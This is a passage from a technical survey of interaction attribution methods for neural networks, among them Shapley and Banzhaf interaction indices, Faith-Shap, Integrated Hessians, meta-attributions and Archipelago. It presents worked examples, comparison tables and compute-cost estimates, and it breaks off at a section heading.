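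The constants B are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6 and B₃ = 0. At k = 2, each variable's score is its Shapley value minus half the interaction index of every pair it belongs to. Variable 1 goes from 3.17 to 3.17 − (4 + 1)/2 = 0.67, and the other two end at 1.67 and −0.33. Each member of a set of r variables therefore receives 1/r − 1/2 of that set's effect, which is zero for a pair and −1/6 for a triple. At k = 3, the pair {1,2} drops from 4 to 4 − 2/2 = 3, and variable 1 rises to 0.67 + 2/6 = 1. The method thus gives Shapley values at k = 1 and Harsanyi interactions at k = 3, the number of variables in this example.

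Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the problem as regression. Their index consists of the scores E that best predict the network's outputs on masked inputs, using only sets of up to k variables:

$$\min_{E}\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le k}E(T)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The fit has to be exact for the fully masked and the fully unmasked input. Written with Harsanyi interactions, the solution is

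$$E(S)=a(S)+(-1)^{k-|S|}\frac{|S|}{k+|S|}\binom{k}{|S|}\sum_{R\supset S,\,|R|>k}\frac{\binom{|R|-1}{k}}{\binom{|R|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\,a(R).$$

For k = 2, each pair gains half of a triple's effect and each single variable loses a sixth of it. The results for the game are below.

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
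| Shapley interaction | 3.17 | 4.17 | 0.67 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 15.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | 8 |
| n-Shapley, k = 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 | −0.33 | 4 | 1 | 1 | – | 8 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 | −0.33 | 4 | 1 | 1 | – | 8 |

Variable 3 has a negative score in the last two rows, although unmasking it never lowers the output. The −0.33 is a regression coefficient and can only be interpreted together with the pair scores. If we use the Faith-Shap scores to predict the output for each masked input, every prediction is 0.33 too low with one variable unmasked and 0.33 too high with two. The Shapley–Taylor predictions are exact with one variable unmasked and 0.67 too high with two. Their summed squared error is twice as large (1.33 against 0.67), but the single-variable Shapley–Taylor scores are easier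 to interpret.

### A lone four-way effect

Four of the indices give the pairs identical scores in this game. The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values with k = 2 always do so by definition, but the other two differ in a larger example, where four variables add 1 to the output when all four are present and otherwise do nothing. No pair has an effect of its own, but an index that reports only small sets has to divide the 1 among those sets. Each of the six pairs gets 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index, 1/4 under Banzhaf, 3/10 under Faith-Shap and 1/6 under Shapley–Taylor. The six Shapley–Taylor scores add up to 1. The Faith-Shap pairs add up to 1.8, and each single variable gets −0.2, which brings the total to 1. The n-Shapley values have the same pair scores as the Shapley interaction index, with −0.25 for each single variable.

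We can explain all these fractions by supposing that each variable outside the pair is unmasked independently with probability p. The expected second difference of a pair in the four-way example is then p², because both of the other variables have to be present. For {1,2} in the three-variable game, it is 3 + 2p. Together, results from Grabisch and colleagues, Dhamdhere and colleagues, and Tsai and colleagues imply that each index corresponds to a rule for choosing p.

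| Index, for pairs | Choice of p | {1,2} in the game | Share of the four-way effect | Weight on nearly empty contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | always 0 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | random, low values more likely | 3.67 | 1/6 | 28% |
| Banzhaf interaction | always 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 | under 0.1% |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | random, middle values more likely | 4 | 3/10 | 8% |
| Shapley interaction | random, all values equally likely | 4 | 1/3 | 16% |

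With three variables, only the average of p matters, and that average is 1/2 for the last three indices. With four variables, the spread of p also matters.

For a pair of words in a twenty-word sentence, the last column gives the share of the weight that falls on contexts with at most two of the other 18 words unmasked. These inputs are the least like the network's training data, so masking artefacts should affect Harsanyi interactions and Shapley–Taylor scores the most. The Banzhaf index gives these contexts little weight, but it gives equally little to nearly intact sentences, which are often the ones of interest.

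An analyst who cares mainly about small edits to the original input can set p to 1, which measures the second difference with everything else unmasked. Fujimoto and colleagues call this the external interaction index, and it gives {1,2} a score of 5. They also describe a "chaining" index, which weights large contexts as heavily as Shapley–Taylor weights small ones and gives the pair a score of 4.33.

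### What singles out each index

Grabisch and Roubens proved that any interaction index satisfying extended versions of Shapley's linearity, dummy and symmetry conditions is a weighted sum of second differences, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets. The extended dummy condition also requires a dummy variable to have no interactions. All the indices above satisfy these three conditions and differ in the one or two further axioms that fix the weights.

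Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom. Under this axiom, the interaction between variables i and j must equal i's score when j is always unmasked minus i's score when j is always masked. In the game, variable 1 adds 4 or 6 when variable 2 is unmasked, 5 on average, and adds 1 when variable 2 is masked, so their interaction is 5 − 1 = 4. The recursion gives the Shapley interaction index if it starts from Shapley values and the Banzhaf interaction index if it starts from Banzhaf values.

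The Banzhaf value is distinguished by 2-efficiency, which requires that when an analyst merges two variables into one unit, the unit's score equals the sum of their separate scores. Shapley values do not satisfy this condition. In the first section's example, merging variables 1 and 2 changes their combined Shapley value from 7.33 to 7. Their Banzhaf values are 3 and 4, and the merged unit's value is 7. However, the Banzhaf values of all three variables add up to 7.5 instead of 8. Banzhaf interaction scores are also consistent under merging, which is useful when it is unclear whether the units should be words or word fragments.

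Fujimoto and colleagues described the recursive axiom as technical and "tailor-made", and derived both indices without it. They replaced it with an axiom about groups of variables that have no effect unless all of them are present. Such a group behaves like one variable, and the axiom requires the index to treat it as one.

The additional axioms for Shapley–Taylor are efficiency and "interaction distribution", which requires that a pure joint effect of a large set contribute nothing to the scores of subsets smaller than k. Tsai and colleagues consider both this axiom and the recursive one less natural than Shapley's original four (linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency). They keep those four and also require the scores to solve a weighted regression of the kind shown above. Only Faith-Shap satisfies all of these requirements.

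Replacing efficiency with the interaction version of 2-efficiency gives Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all masked inputs equally in the regression. Its scores for sets of size k are the Banzhaf interactions. This continues older work, recounted in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010), which showed that the Banzhaf interaction index gives the leading coefficients of the best least-squares approximation. Faith-Banzhaf fits better when masked inputs are weighted equally, and Faith-Shap fits better under Shapley's weights. Kim and Lee's (2026) description of Faith-Shap in *TT-FSI* as "the principled choice when explanation fidelity matters" therefore holds for fidelity under Shapley's weights.

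Sarpong and Commey argue that, for single-variable scores, asking which method is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This seems right for interactions too, though some axioms matter more for some uses than for others.

### Disputes over size and sign

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates joint effects. Their example is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each variable is 0 or 1. Each pair of variables gets c/2 under the Shapley interaction index, for a total of 1.5c, compared with c/3 and a total of c under the Shapley–Taylor index. For a product of n variables, the Shapley interaction scores of the pairs add up to n/2, although the product is at most 1.

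n-Shapley values correct the total by subtracting half of each pair score from each variable in the pair. But each variable's own effect is then 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6, even though each variable adds 1 on its own. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its formula gives 1 − c/6.) Faith-Shap gives the same values here, so the same objection applies.

Their second example is a majority vote among three variables, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. Every pair has a Shapley interaction index of 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find unexpected for a function that depends entirely on combinations. The index is 0 because it averages two opposite effects. The pair's second difference is +1 when the third variable is masked, because both votes are needed, and −1 when it is present, because either vote is enough. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 only because it puts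 more weight on the masked context.

Tsai and colleagues criticize Shapley–Taylor for this extra weight. In their example, 11 people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person present contributes 1, but every pair present incurs a small penalty for friction. The table gives the score for a pair of people.

| Index, for pairs | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | +0.10 | 0 |
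| Shapley interaction | 0 | −0.10 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −0.11 | −0.21 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the four indices disagree even on the sign. Tsai and colleagues regard −0.1 as the right answer. The indices disagree because the second difference changes sign depending on who else is present, and each index weights these contexts differently. The second difference is +1.9 when nobody else is present, because the two people need each other to start. It is −1.1 with one other person present and −0.1 in the remaining 502 of 512 contexts. In a second example with growing returns, the pattern reverses. Faith-Shap and Banzhaf give positive pair scores (0.07 and 0.09), while Shapley–Taylor and the Shapley interaction index give negative ones (−0.29 and −0.12).

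Each paper uses examples that favour its own index, so they don't settle which one is better in general. But they show that a pair's score can hide a change of sign between contexts. Averaging separately for each context size reveals such changes, and the section on interaction size uses these averages.

These disputes disappear when the network has no interactions larger than k. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* proves that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap then all recover the network's actual components, so they agree with one another and with the Harsanyi interactions. If two of these indices disagree on the same prediction, the network must therefore have interactions larger than k. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because the effects of larger interactions can cancel. Such interactions occur in practice. The same paper's n-Shapley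 plots for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, indicate that its income predictions depend on very large interactions.

### Matching the index to the question

All these indices are weighted sums of Harsanyi interactions, so one substitute model fitted to the network's outputs is enough to compute many of them. The software in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) computes up to ten indices. Some indices still take more computation to estimate than others, but the choice should depend first on the purpose of the analysis.

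- **Finding the exact combinations behind an output.** Harsanyi interactions reproduce every masked output and keep effects of different sizes apart. The list may be very long, and many entries depend on heavily masked inputs.
- **Measuring how much two variables depend on each other across contexts.** The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are direct averages for this purpose. Banzhaf is preferable if the grouping of variables may change. Adding up the scores of either index has no useful meaning.
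- **Dividing the output among single variables and small sets.** Shapley–Taylor does this without changing the separate effects, but its scores for sets of size k mix their own interactions with all larger ones.
- **Predicting the output on masked inputs with a short formula.** Faith-Shap suits this use. Readers should treat its scores as coefficients and avoid interpreting one on its own.
- **Seeing what a set of Shapley values conceals.** n-Shapley values start from the familiar scores and show how they change as larger interactions become visible.

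Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap to explain a language model that classified film reviews. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie," Faith-Shap gave "Never" and "forgot" negative scores individually but gave the pair a score of +0.818. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a similar effect with Shapley–Taylor in "won't be disappointed", where the interaction made up 78% of the total change in the score.

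### Substitution or switching off

A negative pair score is also ambiguous in a way that no choice of weights can fix. In Oh's two examples from the first section, the second difference is −1 both when the two switches are substitutes and when switch 2 blocks switch 1 by being off. With no other variables, there is only one context, so every index above gives the pair −1 in both cases.

The single-variable scores do differ between the two cases. The Harsanyi interactions of the two switches are 1 and 1 for the substitutes, and 1 and 0 in the blocking case. Their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for the substitutes, and 0.5 and −0.5 in the blocking case.

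Even without blocking, the sign of a pair score has to be interpreted alongside the signs of its members' scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues analysed a random forest that predicted house prices and found that most of the influential pairs were substitutes. For houses predicted to be cheaper than average, the separate effects were negative and the pair scores positive, because two features together lowered the predicted price by less than the sum of their separate effects.

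For larger sets, the sign is even harder to interpret. When any one of three switches is enough, the triple's score is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1, the same as when all three are required. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) suggests that one might instead expect a strongly negative score when each member of a group can succeed alone, and a strongly positive one when the group works only if all its members act together.

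Oh's reply is to label how each variable acts in a prediction. The method uses three averages over a sample of background cases: the variable's effect when only it comes from the input being explained (A), its effect when all the other variables do too (B), and the effect of those other variables without it (C). The difference B − A is the second difference between the variable and everything else taken together. The labels follow from a few rules:

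- *inactive*: A and B are both negligible, by default below a tenth of the output's standard deviation over the background cases
- *standalone*: A and B are about equal
- *reversed*: A and B have opposite signs
- *amplified*: B is larger than A in size
- *redundant*: B is smaller than A, and the other variables alone reproduce at least half of the lost effect
- *gated*: B is smaller than A, and the other variables do not make up for it

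For switch 1, A is 1 and B is 0 in both of Oh's examples. When the switches are substitutes, C is 1, so switch 1 is redundant. In the blocking case, C is 0, so switch 1 is gated. In the double negative "never fails", with the other words left unmasked, "never" has an effect of −3 on its own and +4 in context, so it is "reversed".

On synthetic functions with known logic, Oh found that interaction values alone never separated substitution from blocking, because the two mechanisms have equal values by construction. The labels identified the two mechanisms with an accuracy of 0.74–0.76, without information about which other variable was involved. On models trained from data, the labels agreed with the underlying logic in 95% of cases. The method was slightly worse than dedicated indices at finding which pairs interact (a precision of 0.86–0.91 against 0.91–0.95), and Oh does not present it as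 a replacement for them.

The labels depend only on a variable's effect when all the other variables are masked and when none are, so they can miss effects that occur when only some are masked. In the three-way majority vote, with all votes present and a fixed baseline of no votes, adding one vote changes nothing when the other two are both absent or both present. All three variables would then be labelled inactive, although together they decide the outcome. Oh's random background cases make this less likely because some already contain one vote.

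An analyst can use the taxonomy with an existing estimator. When Oh applied the same rules to Shapley interaction values, together with the scores of the remaining variables, overall accuracy was 0.88–0.91, compared with 0.86–0.88 for the original method. Reporting single-variable scores beside a negative pair score can therefore resolve much of the ambiguity.

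## Measuring interactions from gradients and weights

Every index in the previous section needs the network's output on masked inputs, often many of them. An analyst with full access to the network can also use its learned weights or its derivatives, which give the rate at which the output changes with an input. Other methods still mask variables but need only a few well-chosen combinations. These shortcuts make it feasible to score every pair among hundreds of variables, but the scores don't always measure the same thing as a second difference.

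### Integrated Hessians

For two very small steps, the second difference divided by the step sizes is approximately the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. The table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian. Computing the Hessian only at the input can miss an interaction. Janizek and colleagues show this with the XOR network from the first section. Its output is flat around all four possible inputs, so every second derivative there is zero. Their method, Integrated Hessians, averages second derivatives along a path from the baseline to the input.

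It builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves all variables together in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x. Variable i gets the score

$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha,$$

and the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Each score is itself a function of the whole input, so we can apply Integrated Gradients a second time and ask how much variable j contributes to variable i's score.

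1. Differentiate φᵢ with respect to xⱼ. Inside the integral, xⱼ is multiplied by α, so the result is (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫ α ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα.
2. Average this over the points b + β(x − b) on the path, and multiply by xⱼ − bⱼ. At each of these points, the factor xᵢ − bᵢ shrinks to β(xᵢ − bᵢ).

For two different variables, this gives the double integral

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\bigl(b+\alpha\beta(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

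The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ has an extra term with a first derivative, because xᵢ also appears in the factor in front of the integral. Janizek and colleagues interpret this entry as the variable's own effect after subtracting its interactions. Each row adds up to its variable's Integrated Gradients score, and the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(b). In practice, a sum over fewer than 300 points approximates the integrals, and about 50 are often enough.

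Many networks use the ReLU function max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. For example, the single unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either is masked with zero. Its second difference is 1, but a computer would find a second derivative of zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/s) log(1 + e^{sz}), a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as s grows. (The paper prints a minus sign in the exponent, which gives the wrong curve.) The network needs no retraining. A smaller s makes the integral easier to compute but moves the explained network further from the original.

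### Benchmarks and applications

To compare speed, Janizek and colleagues computed all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. With 500 variables, even a rough sampling estimate of the Shapley interaction index would have taken about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was far faster, and at that size it was also faster than several simpler methods, because standard software computes the second derivatives in parallel.

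Researchers compared the accuracy of Integrated Hessians with that of other methods on simulated data with ten variables and 20 pairwise interactions. For each method, they removed the interactions it ranked highest, retrained the network and recorded how quickly the error rose. Integrated Hessians did better than every method not based on Shapley values for all five types of interaction, and about as well as the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor. The data contained no interactions among three or more variables, so the test did not measure how well the method handles them.

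In a sentiment classifier, "painfully" had a negative score of its own but interacted positively with "funny" in "painfully funny". In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the negative adjectives interacted positively with one another because each adds less negative sentiment when the others are present.

A larger application used 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells from patients responded to pairs of drugs, with 1,235 input variables. The drug venetoclax had the largest single-variable effect, but the size of this effect varied between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed part of this variation to a negative interaction with a second drug, artemisinin, and separate data supported that interaction (p = 0.0002). The interaction tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer genes.

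### Joint effects that end up in single-variable scores

The network f = x₁x₂ shows a problem with the method. With both inputs at 1 and baselines of 0, the whole output of 1 is an interaction. The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so each off-diagonal entry is 1/4. The two diagonal entries are also 1/4 each, so the method assigns half of the interaction to the diagonal.

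| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **x₂** | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The two off-diagonal entries sum to 1/2, so only half of the effect is credited to the interaction. The other half is credited to the variables' own effects, which should be zero. The result for the ReLU unit above is slightly worse. With a very sharp SoftPlus, its diagonal entries are about 0.33 each and its off-diagonal entries about 0.17 each, so roughly two thirds of a purely joint effect is counted as separate effects.

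*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) derives the general rule. For a product of powers, entry (i, j) gets a share mᵢmⱼ/M² of the effect, where mᵢ is the exponent of variable i and M is the sum of the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the two entries for the pair together get only about 2% of the effect, and x₁ alone gets about 98%. Assigning part of an interaction to single variables can therefore change which interactions rank highest, as well as shrinking them all.

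They propose two repairs. The first assigns each single variable and each pair its Harsanyi interaction directly, and uses Integrated Hessians only to distribute the effects of larger sets. The second, Sum of Powers, resembles Shapley–Taylor but takes the variables' exponents into account. For x₁²x₂x₃, it gives 3/8 to each of the two pairs containing x₁ and 1/4 to the remaining pair, whereas Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

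### Meta-attributions

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, make the same criticism of any method that applies an attribution rule to its own output. They trace the leak to the fact that both variables move together along the path. Their alternative keeps variable i unmasked and treats its score as the output of a new game, the "metagame", in which the other variables are the players. The influence of j on i's score is j's Shapley value in that game:

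$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\bigr].$$

Here φᵢ(S) is variable i's score when only the variables in S are unmasked. The variable's own effect is its score when all other variables are masked.

For f = x₁x₂, the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ is 0 with x₂ masked and 1/2 with x₂ unmasked, so all of the 1/2 counts as the influence of x₂ and x₁ gets no effect of its own. The next table uses an example from the paper, f = x₁ + x₁x₂², again with inputs of 1 and baselines of 0. The output is 2. x₁ alone contributes 1, and the pair jointly contributes the other 1.

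| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂ on x₁'s score | x₁ on x₂'s score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Metagame with Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Metagame with Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Metagame with gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The metagame separates the effects correctly in all three versions, but it inherits other faults of the attribution rule. Gradient × input, for example, multiplies each variable by the output's derivative with respect to it at the input. Neither the resulting scores nor the meta-attributions built on them add up to the output.

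Adding the metagame's scores for both directions gives a familiar pair score for two of these rules, the Shapley–Taylor index for the Shapley value and Sum of Powers for Integrated Gradients. The metagame is useful in practice because it gives pair scores for rules that use a network's attention or gradients and previously gave only single-variable scores.

Baniecki and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They arranged four labelled images in a grid and measured how much of the interaction strength linked each object word to the right image. Guessing scores 0.25. When the text named all four objects, a gradient-based rule called Grad-ECLIP scored 0.25 alone, as expected, because single-variable scores cannot link a particular word to a particular patch. Adding the metagame raised its score to 0.84. A more demanding comparison is with two much slower methods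 designed for interactions, which scored 0.79 and 0.86. The evidence for language models is more limited, and they describe it as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts. Meta-attributions also require masking, so the choice of baseline remains a problem.

### Reading interactions from the weights

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, used a network's weights to find interactions, without derivatives or masking. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, relies on the fact that a network can combine two inputs non-additively only if their paths meet in a hidden unit, one of the small computations between input and output. If the paths never meet, the final layer adds their effects.

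The method examines only the first hidden layer. Each unit there computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies ReLU. For a set of variables S, the score is

$$\omega(S)=\sum_{u} z_u\,\min_{i\in S}|W_{ui}|,$$

where W_{ui} is the weight from input i to unit u, and z_u is the unit's influence on the output, computed by multiplying the absolute weights of all later layers. The minimum makes the score zero if the unit ignores any variable in S. To find larger sets, the method takes each unit's two strongest inputs, then its three strongest, and so on, which avoids a search through all 2ⁿ subsets.

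On ten synthetic functions, the method had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a much slower method based on decision trees. (AUC is the probability that a method ranks a true interaction above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On California house prices, the method ranked the interaction between longitude and latitude highest. Adding two detected interactions to a purely additive model, in which each variable has a separate effect, closed 99% of the performance gap between that model and the full network.

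The main assumption is that the important interactions appear in the first layer. If one first-layer unit takes only x₁ as input, another takes only x₂, and a later unit combines them, the score is zero even though the inputs interact. The score can also be positive when there is no interaction. For example, max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0) always equals x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, but the score is 2 because both units give both inputs a weight of size 1. Tsang and colleagues consider such exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network, but Janizek and colleagues object in principle that two networks computing the same function can get different scores.

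Correlated inputs can also cause false or missed detections, and the method often reports three pairwise interactions among the same three variables as one three-way interaction. It works only for plain feedforward networks, not transformers. Its scores have no sign and describe the network as a whole, so they can't be used to explain why a particular patient received a high risk score.

### Archipelago: detection first, attribution second

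Three years later, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu returned to masking in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, but used very few contexts. Their system, Archipelago, finds the interacting variables and scores their effect in separate steps.

The first step, ArchDetect, computes a pair's second difference once with all other variables unmasked and once with all of them masked, then averages the squares of the two values. For the three-variable game, this gives (5² + 3²)/2 = 17 for the pair {1,2} and (2² + 0²)/2 = 2 for {1,3}. Squaring prevents opposite effects from cancelling, so the method detects the pairs in a three-way majority vote, where the Shapley interaction index is zero. Testing every pair of 20 variables takes 422 network calls, while evaluating every masked input would take over a million.

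Tsang and colleagues argue that the contexts in between matter little, because real words should rarely have a special interaction with meaningless mask tokens. In their experiments, adding a third context changed the top-ranked pairs much less than adding the second. Even so, ArchDetect can miss every interaction in a single ReLU unit. One example is max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) with all inputs at 1 and baselines of 0. For any pair, the second difference is 1 when exactly one of the other two variables is unmasked, but it is 0 when both are masked or both are unmasked, and ArchDetect uses only those last two contexts.

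Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into separate groups. The second step, ArchAttribute, gives each group S the score v(S) − v(∅), the group's total effect with everything else masked. For {1,2} in the game, the score is 6, the sum of the variables' separate effects (1 and 2) and their interaction (3).

This explains a dispute over the sentence about the "bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Archipelago gives "bad" and "awful" together a negative score, and Tsang and colleagues call the positive scores from Integrated Hessians and Shapley–Taylor uninterpretable. Suppose each adjective alone lowers the sentiment by 2 and both together lower it by 3. The total effect is −3, and the interaction is +1 because the separate effects add up to −4. Both numbers are correct, but Archipelago measures the total effect, while the other two methods measure the interaction.

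The same distinction matters for Archipelago's main result. Its most extreme phrase scores had a correlation of 0.836 with human sentiment labels, compared with 0.286 for Shapley–Taylor and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. This test favours ArchAttribute because people label the sentiment of a whole phrase, which is a total effect. The result is good evidence that the scores are easy to interpret, but not that Archipelago measures interactions more accurately.

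### Fourteen ways of sharing out the same effects

Methods that report only single-variable scores also have to assign the effects of interactions to individual variables. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) showed that fourteen such methods differ mainly in how they assign these effects.

They start from the network's Taylor expansion, which writes the output as a sum of products of powers of (xᵢ − bᵢ). Some terms contain one variable and others contain several. All the terms containing exactly the variables in S add up to the Harsanyi interaction a(S), so derivatives and masking describe the same underlying effects. Each method's score for variable i then has the form

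$$A_i=\sum_{S\neq\varnothing}w_{i,S}\,a(S),$$

where the weight is the share of each effect that goes to variable i.

Their example is a network that recognises a study room with the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. When all three objects are present, the output is 5.

| Method | Who gets a joint effect | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | members, in equal shares | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
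| Integrated Gradients | members, in proportion to their exponents | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Occlusion-1 (mask one variable) | every member gets all of it | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The first two methods give the same result here because every exponent is 1. Both assign each variable its full separate effect, so their results can differ on a smooth network only if it has interactions. Comparing them with the same baseline is therefore a test for interactions that takes little compute, though matching results don't rule interactions out.

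Deng and colleagues propose that a fair method should cover nearly all the terms of the expansion, give no credit for an interaction to variables outside it, and distribute each effect exactly once. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale meet all three conditions. Occlusion-1 counts joint effects more than once, and LRP-αβ can credit a variable for interactions it takes no part in.

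The unification is less complete for methods that pass scores backwards through the network, such as DeepLIFT, because the theorems describe them one layer at a time. Deng and colleagues describe gradient × input as using only separate effects, but this depends on where the expansion starts. In the study-room formula, the derivatives at the full input give scores of 5, 2 and 2, which include the joint effect. Deng and colleagues checked seven of the methods on handwritten digits and found errors below 3%. However, they placed the baseline close to the input and used only terms up to the second degree, so the check doesn't show that a short expansion describes a network far from its baseline.

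### When to use these methods instead of masking

Gradients are most useful when the values between the baseline and the input are meaningful. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with equal inputs, the Shapley value divides the credit equally, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁. If the variables are drug doses, a patient could receive the intermediate doses, and it may matter that the output depends much more steeply on one drug.

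This sensitivity is misleading when x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, because x₁x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ then have the same output for every possible input. Masking gives both networks an interaction of 1. Integrated Hessians gives the pair 0.50 in the first network and 0.02 in the second, and the difference comes entirely from inputs that cannot occur. Text has a similar problem, because the path runs through numerical blends of a word and its baseline that don't correspond to any word.

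Integrated Hessians suits networks with hundreds of continuous inputs, where masking every pair would take too long. Its off-diagonal entries can suggest which pairs to examine, but its diagonal entries are unreliable measures of each variable's separate effect. For a plain feedforward network trained on tabular data, Neural Interaction Detection quickly finds candidate interactions across the whole dataset. ArchDetect is the better choice when the analyst can query the network but cannot see inside it. In each case, computing second differences on masked inputs is a useful check on the top pairs. Checking a pair in two contexts takes at most eight network calls, and adding a third context with about half of the other variables masked can catch some of the interactions that ArchDetect misses.

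## Computing interactions on a limited budget

Computing an interaction index exactly requires the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked inputs, where n is the number of variables. The total time depends on n and the time per network call.

| Variables | Masked inputs | At 10 ms per call | At 1 second per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours | 12 days |
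| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ years | 4 × 10²² years |

The number of interaction scores also grows with the size of the sets being scored. A hundred variables have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five, so even listing the candidates soon becomes impractical. The estimators in this section need far fewer calls to the network, but they introduce random error, rely on assumptions about the network, or both.

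### When every masked input is affordable

With up to about 15 variables, and sometimes up to 25, the simplest choice is to run the network on every masked input. Computing the interactions from the outputs then takes little compute if we go through the variables one at a time. For each set that contains the current variable, we subtract the number stored for the same set without it. Three passes turn the outputs of the three-variable game into its Harsanyi interactions.

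| Set | Output v | After variable 1 | After variable 2 | After variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| {1,3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Twenty variables require about 10 million subtractions, which a laptop does in well under a second. Most other indices are then weighted sums of the values in the last column.

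Faith-Shap takes more computation, because the score of each small set includes a correction from every larger set that contains it. Kim and Lee speed this up with a tensor train, which writes a huge table as a product of small tables, one per variable. This works because the weight in the correction depends only on the sizes of the two sets, so the calculation can go through the variables once while keeping a running count of each size. For scores up to triples among 20 variables, these counts have at most 84 combinations.

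TT-FSI computed Faith-Shap interactions among up to three variables in 25 milliseconds for 14 variables and in 8 seconds for 20. The exact mode of shapiq, a widely used Python package for Shapley interactions, took 2 seconds for 14 variables and ran out of memory at 16. For n variables, the tested version of shapiq stored a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ table with nonzero entries only on its diagonal. At 14 variables, TT-FSI used 21 MB and shapiq used 4.1 GB.

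These savings apply only after the network has produced all 2ⁿ outputs. At 10 ms per call, running the network for 20 variables takes almost three hours, and TT-FSI then takes 8 seconds. Kim and Lee put the practical limit at about 25 variables, which requires 33 million calls. They also report that TT-FSI is faster than sampling methods at 14 variables, but that comparison used a sampling budget of 10,000 calls out of a possible 16,384, so sampling could not reduce the number of calls by much.

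### Sampling, with every call used for every score

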